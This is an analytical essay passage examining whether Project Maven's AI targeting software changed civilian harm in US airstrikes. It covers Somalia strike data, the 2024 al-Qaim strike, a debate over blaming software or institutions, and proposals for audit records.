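The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from Somalia, where Maven's first algorithms arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The counts come from Airwars, and *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises them. The deaths per strike in the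 table are calculated from those counts.

| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came with the rise in strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had not changed, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The rise in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

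The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The two rates are about nine in 64 strikes (one in seven) and about 31 in 153 (one in five). If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in four.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which lifted Obama-era restrictions, according to The Intercept (2019). Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo (2026), in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*, writes that the new rules also let lower-ranking commanders authorise strikes. Shabibi acknowledges these changes and adds that the military began to use private contractors more.

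The looser rules applied throughout the two years after Maven arrived but only in about the last nine months of the period before it. The number of strikes had already surged by then. A better test would compare those nine months with the period after Maven, although it would leave few strikes to count. Researchers could also look for a country where the rules loosened in the same way but Maven did not arrive.

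A wider study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 American and US-led air operations in four countries between 2007 and May 2025. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the study linked the civilian toll to the rules for authorising strikes and to how much civilian harm commanders could accept. That link could have other causes, but it makes the rule change in Somalia a serious alternative to Maven as an explanation.

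It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven. According to Manson, analysts soon stopped using the first version, so the comparison may partly measure the effect of software that was not in use.

The result also depends on whose count is used. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars includes strikes that the US military has not confirmed, and rates a claim of civilian harm "fair" if it has at least two credible sources. Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* reports that US Africa Command had at that time acknowledged causing only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. By that count, deaths rose from zero to two, far too few to show a trend.

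Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven increased harm. They would look much the same if Maven had made no difference, or if it had prevented a few deaths while the looser rules caused many more. Shabibi also accepts that firm conclusions are almost impossible because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used AI.

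The comparison would be hard to repeat with today's much better software. Oladipo counts 144 American strikes in Somalia in the first year of Trump's second term, but Africa Command has stopped giving reporters casualty estimates.

### Evidence that AI has reduced harm

Evidence of a benefit is even scarcer. Lewis and Ilachinski mention Australian field experiments that showed the value of software for recognising protected symbols such as the red cross. The result is promising for hospitals with visible emblems, but an experiment cannot show that fewer patients died in a war. In June 2025 a US Air Force squadron in Nevada tested an AI tool that makes recommendations to dynamic targeting teams. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the stated aims were to reduce the teams' mental workload and speed up parts of the process, and it mentions no measure of civilian harm.

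Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no figures. The company may be right about some strikes. If a check stops an attack on a clinic, journalists have no strike to report, so outsiders hear mostly about failures. The armed forces could correct this bias by publishing how many proposed strikes they cancelled after software found signs of civilians.

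In *V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, the commentator benvanroo argues that overloaded staff cause many mistakes and imagines an automatic check for outdated intelligence being used at Minab. Such a check could help a force that acts on its warnings, but commanders reportedly overrode similar warnings before the strike.

### The strike at al-Qaim

Outsiders sometimes cannot classify even a single strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. In al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, a missile hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away, according to his brother. Local reports also described damage to a field hospital and the deaths of up to five legally protected medical workers who belonged to an Iranian-backed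 militia.

Later that month Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets: "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats." The military later admitted killing al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. Airwars and The Independent therefore suggested in March 2026 that he might be the first civilian the US military had admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike.

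A Central Command spokesperson rejected this, saying an internal investigation had found "no indication" that AI played any part in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 Moore had described. The command also said analysts had made no errors in vetting the target or estimating the collateral damage, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

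Central Command's two statements are compatible if the investigators never looked for AI, but in that case the first has almost no value as evidence. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that none covered the technology used to choose the target. Dorsey told The Independent that the command's answer implied it was not keeping records of its targeting assessments. But the records may exist, and the spokesperson may have been unable to see them or chosen not to search.

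Moore's quoted words also leave doubt about whether the software helped to find every target that night, because they describe how Central Command used it in general. The software might have detected a rocket launcher elsewhere while people chose the target in al-Qaim from older intelligence.

Even if Maven found the target, it did not necessarily cause al-Rawi's death. Airwars' incident record cites local sources who said armed groups were using the residential area. If the car was a lawful target and nobody noticed him beside it, his death was collateral damage and the software may have identified the car correctly. If the car belonged to a civilian, the strike was a misidentification. The military has not published enough to tell which happened.

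### Whether the software or the institution is to blame

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, thinks people spend too much effort asking whether AI was involved. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) attributes the mistakes in Minab, Kunduz and the Kabul drone strike to a poor process for choosing targets. AI can magnify old errors and add new ones, but a committed institution could design around most of these problems. The Pentagon was building a process to do this before it cut its civilian-harm programme.

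Crootof also wants a way to compensate civilians harmed by accident, because neither international nor American law guarantees them a remedy. Regular payments would give the armed forces a reason to prevent even errors that involve no crime. Al-Rawi's family, who say they received no money from the United States, would be obvious candidates for such a scheme.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute emphasizes the technology more. Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that AI systems are often used to "launder accountability", meaning that users can blame a machine for a human decision. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a recommendation came from AI, and it can be hard to determine why a large language model gave a particular answer. Khlaaf sees little practical difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon if people merely approve what the software proposes.

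Khlaaf thinks responsibility belongs to the people who design and deploy these systems, and Crootof likewise would not excuse a commander who relied on a bad one. They disagree about whether it is worth establishing what part AI played in a strike. Crootof has the better explanation of how strikes like the one at Minab happen, since similar ones happened without AI. But Khlaaf is right that an institution cannot fix a process if it doesn't know what the software contributed. At Minab, the right remedy depends partly on whether Maven displayed the warnings about old records.

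Khlaaf goes too far in suggesting that the purpose of AI systems is to avoid blame. The Pentagon has kept its report on Minab secret, and that would obscure responsibility whether or not software had played a part. Software can make responsibility clearer by recording details that people easily forget, such as who opened a file and when.

Crootof also separates technology from institutions too sharply. If software lets an army prepare targets with 20 people instead of 2,000, the army may decide that it no longer needs the others, some of whom would have asked questions.

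Decades later, it is still hard to assign blame for the USS Vincennes mistaking an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet. Crootof writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner and the crew deferred to it. Kahn and colleagues write that the system was correct and the crew rejected its identification. Until someone settles which account is right, the case is poor evidence that crews trust faulty systems or that they override correct ones.

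### The records a fair comparison would need

A useful record would begin before the strike and show, for each proposed target, whether software detected the site, retrieved it from an old list, ranked it, translated a message about it or only drafted the paperwork. "AI-assisted" could describe any of these, and they carry very different risks. The record would also need the software version, the age of the evidence, the time each reviewer spent and any warning that someone overrode.

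Researchers would need the same information about targets that commanders rejected. Otherwise they would see the hospitals that software helped put on a list but not those it helped remove. They would also need to know the rules of engagement and whether the target was planned or dynamic, because the Somalia figures show how easily a change in rules can look like an effect of software.

After a strike, someone outside the unit responsible should establish what the site was, who was harmed, and whether the cause was misidentification, collateral damage or a weapon that missed its target. Hathaway and Khan list incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, and units that investigate themselves, among the flaws in past American inquiries. Even a perfect record of what the software did would be of little use if the military wrongly counted dead civilians as fighters.

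Maven supported almost all of about 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so there are hardly any strikes without it to compare. A force could instead ask reviewers to record a verdict on each target before they see the software's output and again afterwards. Every target would still get the software check before any strike, and researchers could count how often the output corrected a mistake or introduced one. This would not measure the effect of a faster campaign. To measure that, the force could introduce new software in some commands earlier than in others and compare error rates and the number of strikes.

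Such a study would need roughly 4,700 strikes with the software and 4,700 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Somalia had 217 strikes in four years. A campaign as large as the one in Iran could supply enough, but only if the military kept the records from the first day.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to develop common practices for auditing military AI and reviewing its use after operations. Much of the raw data would have to stay secret because it could reveal sources and locations. An independent inspector with access to the data could still publish the number of strikes, the checks performed, the targets cancelled and the confirmed mistakes, broken down by what the software did.
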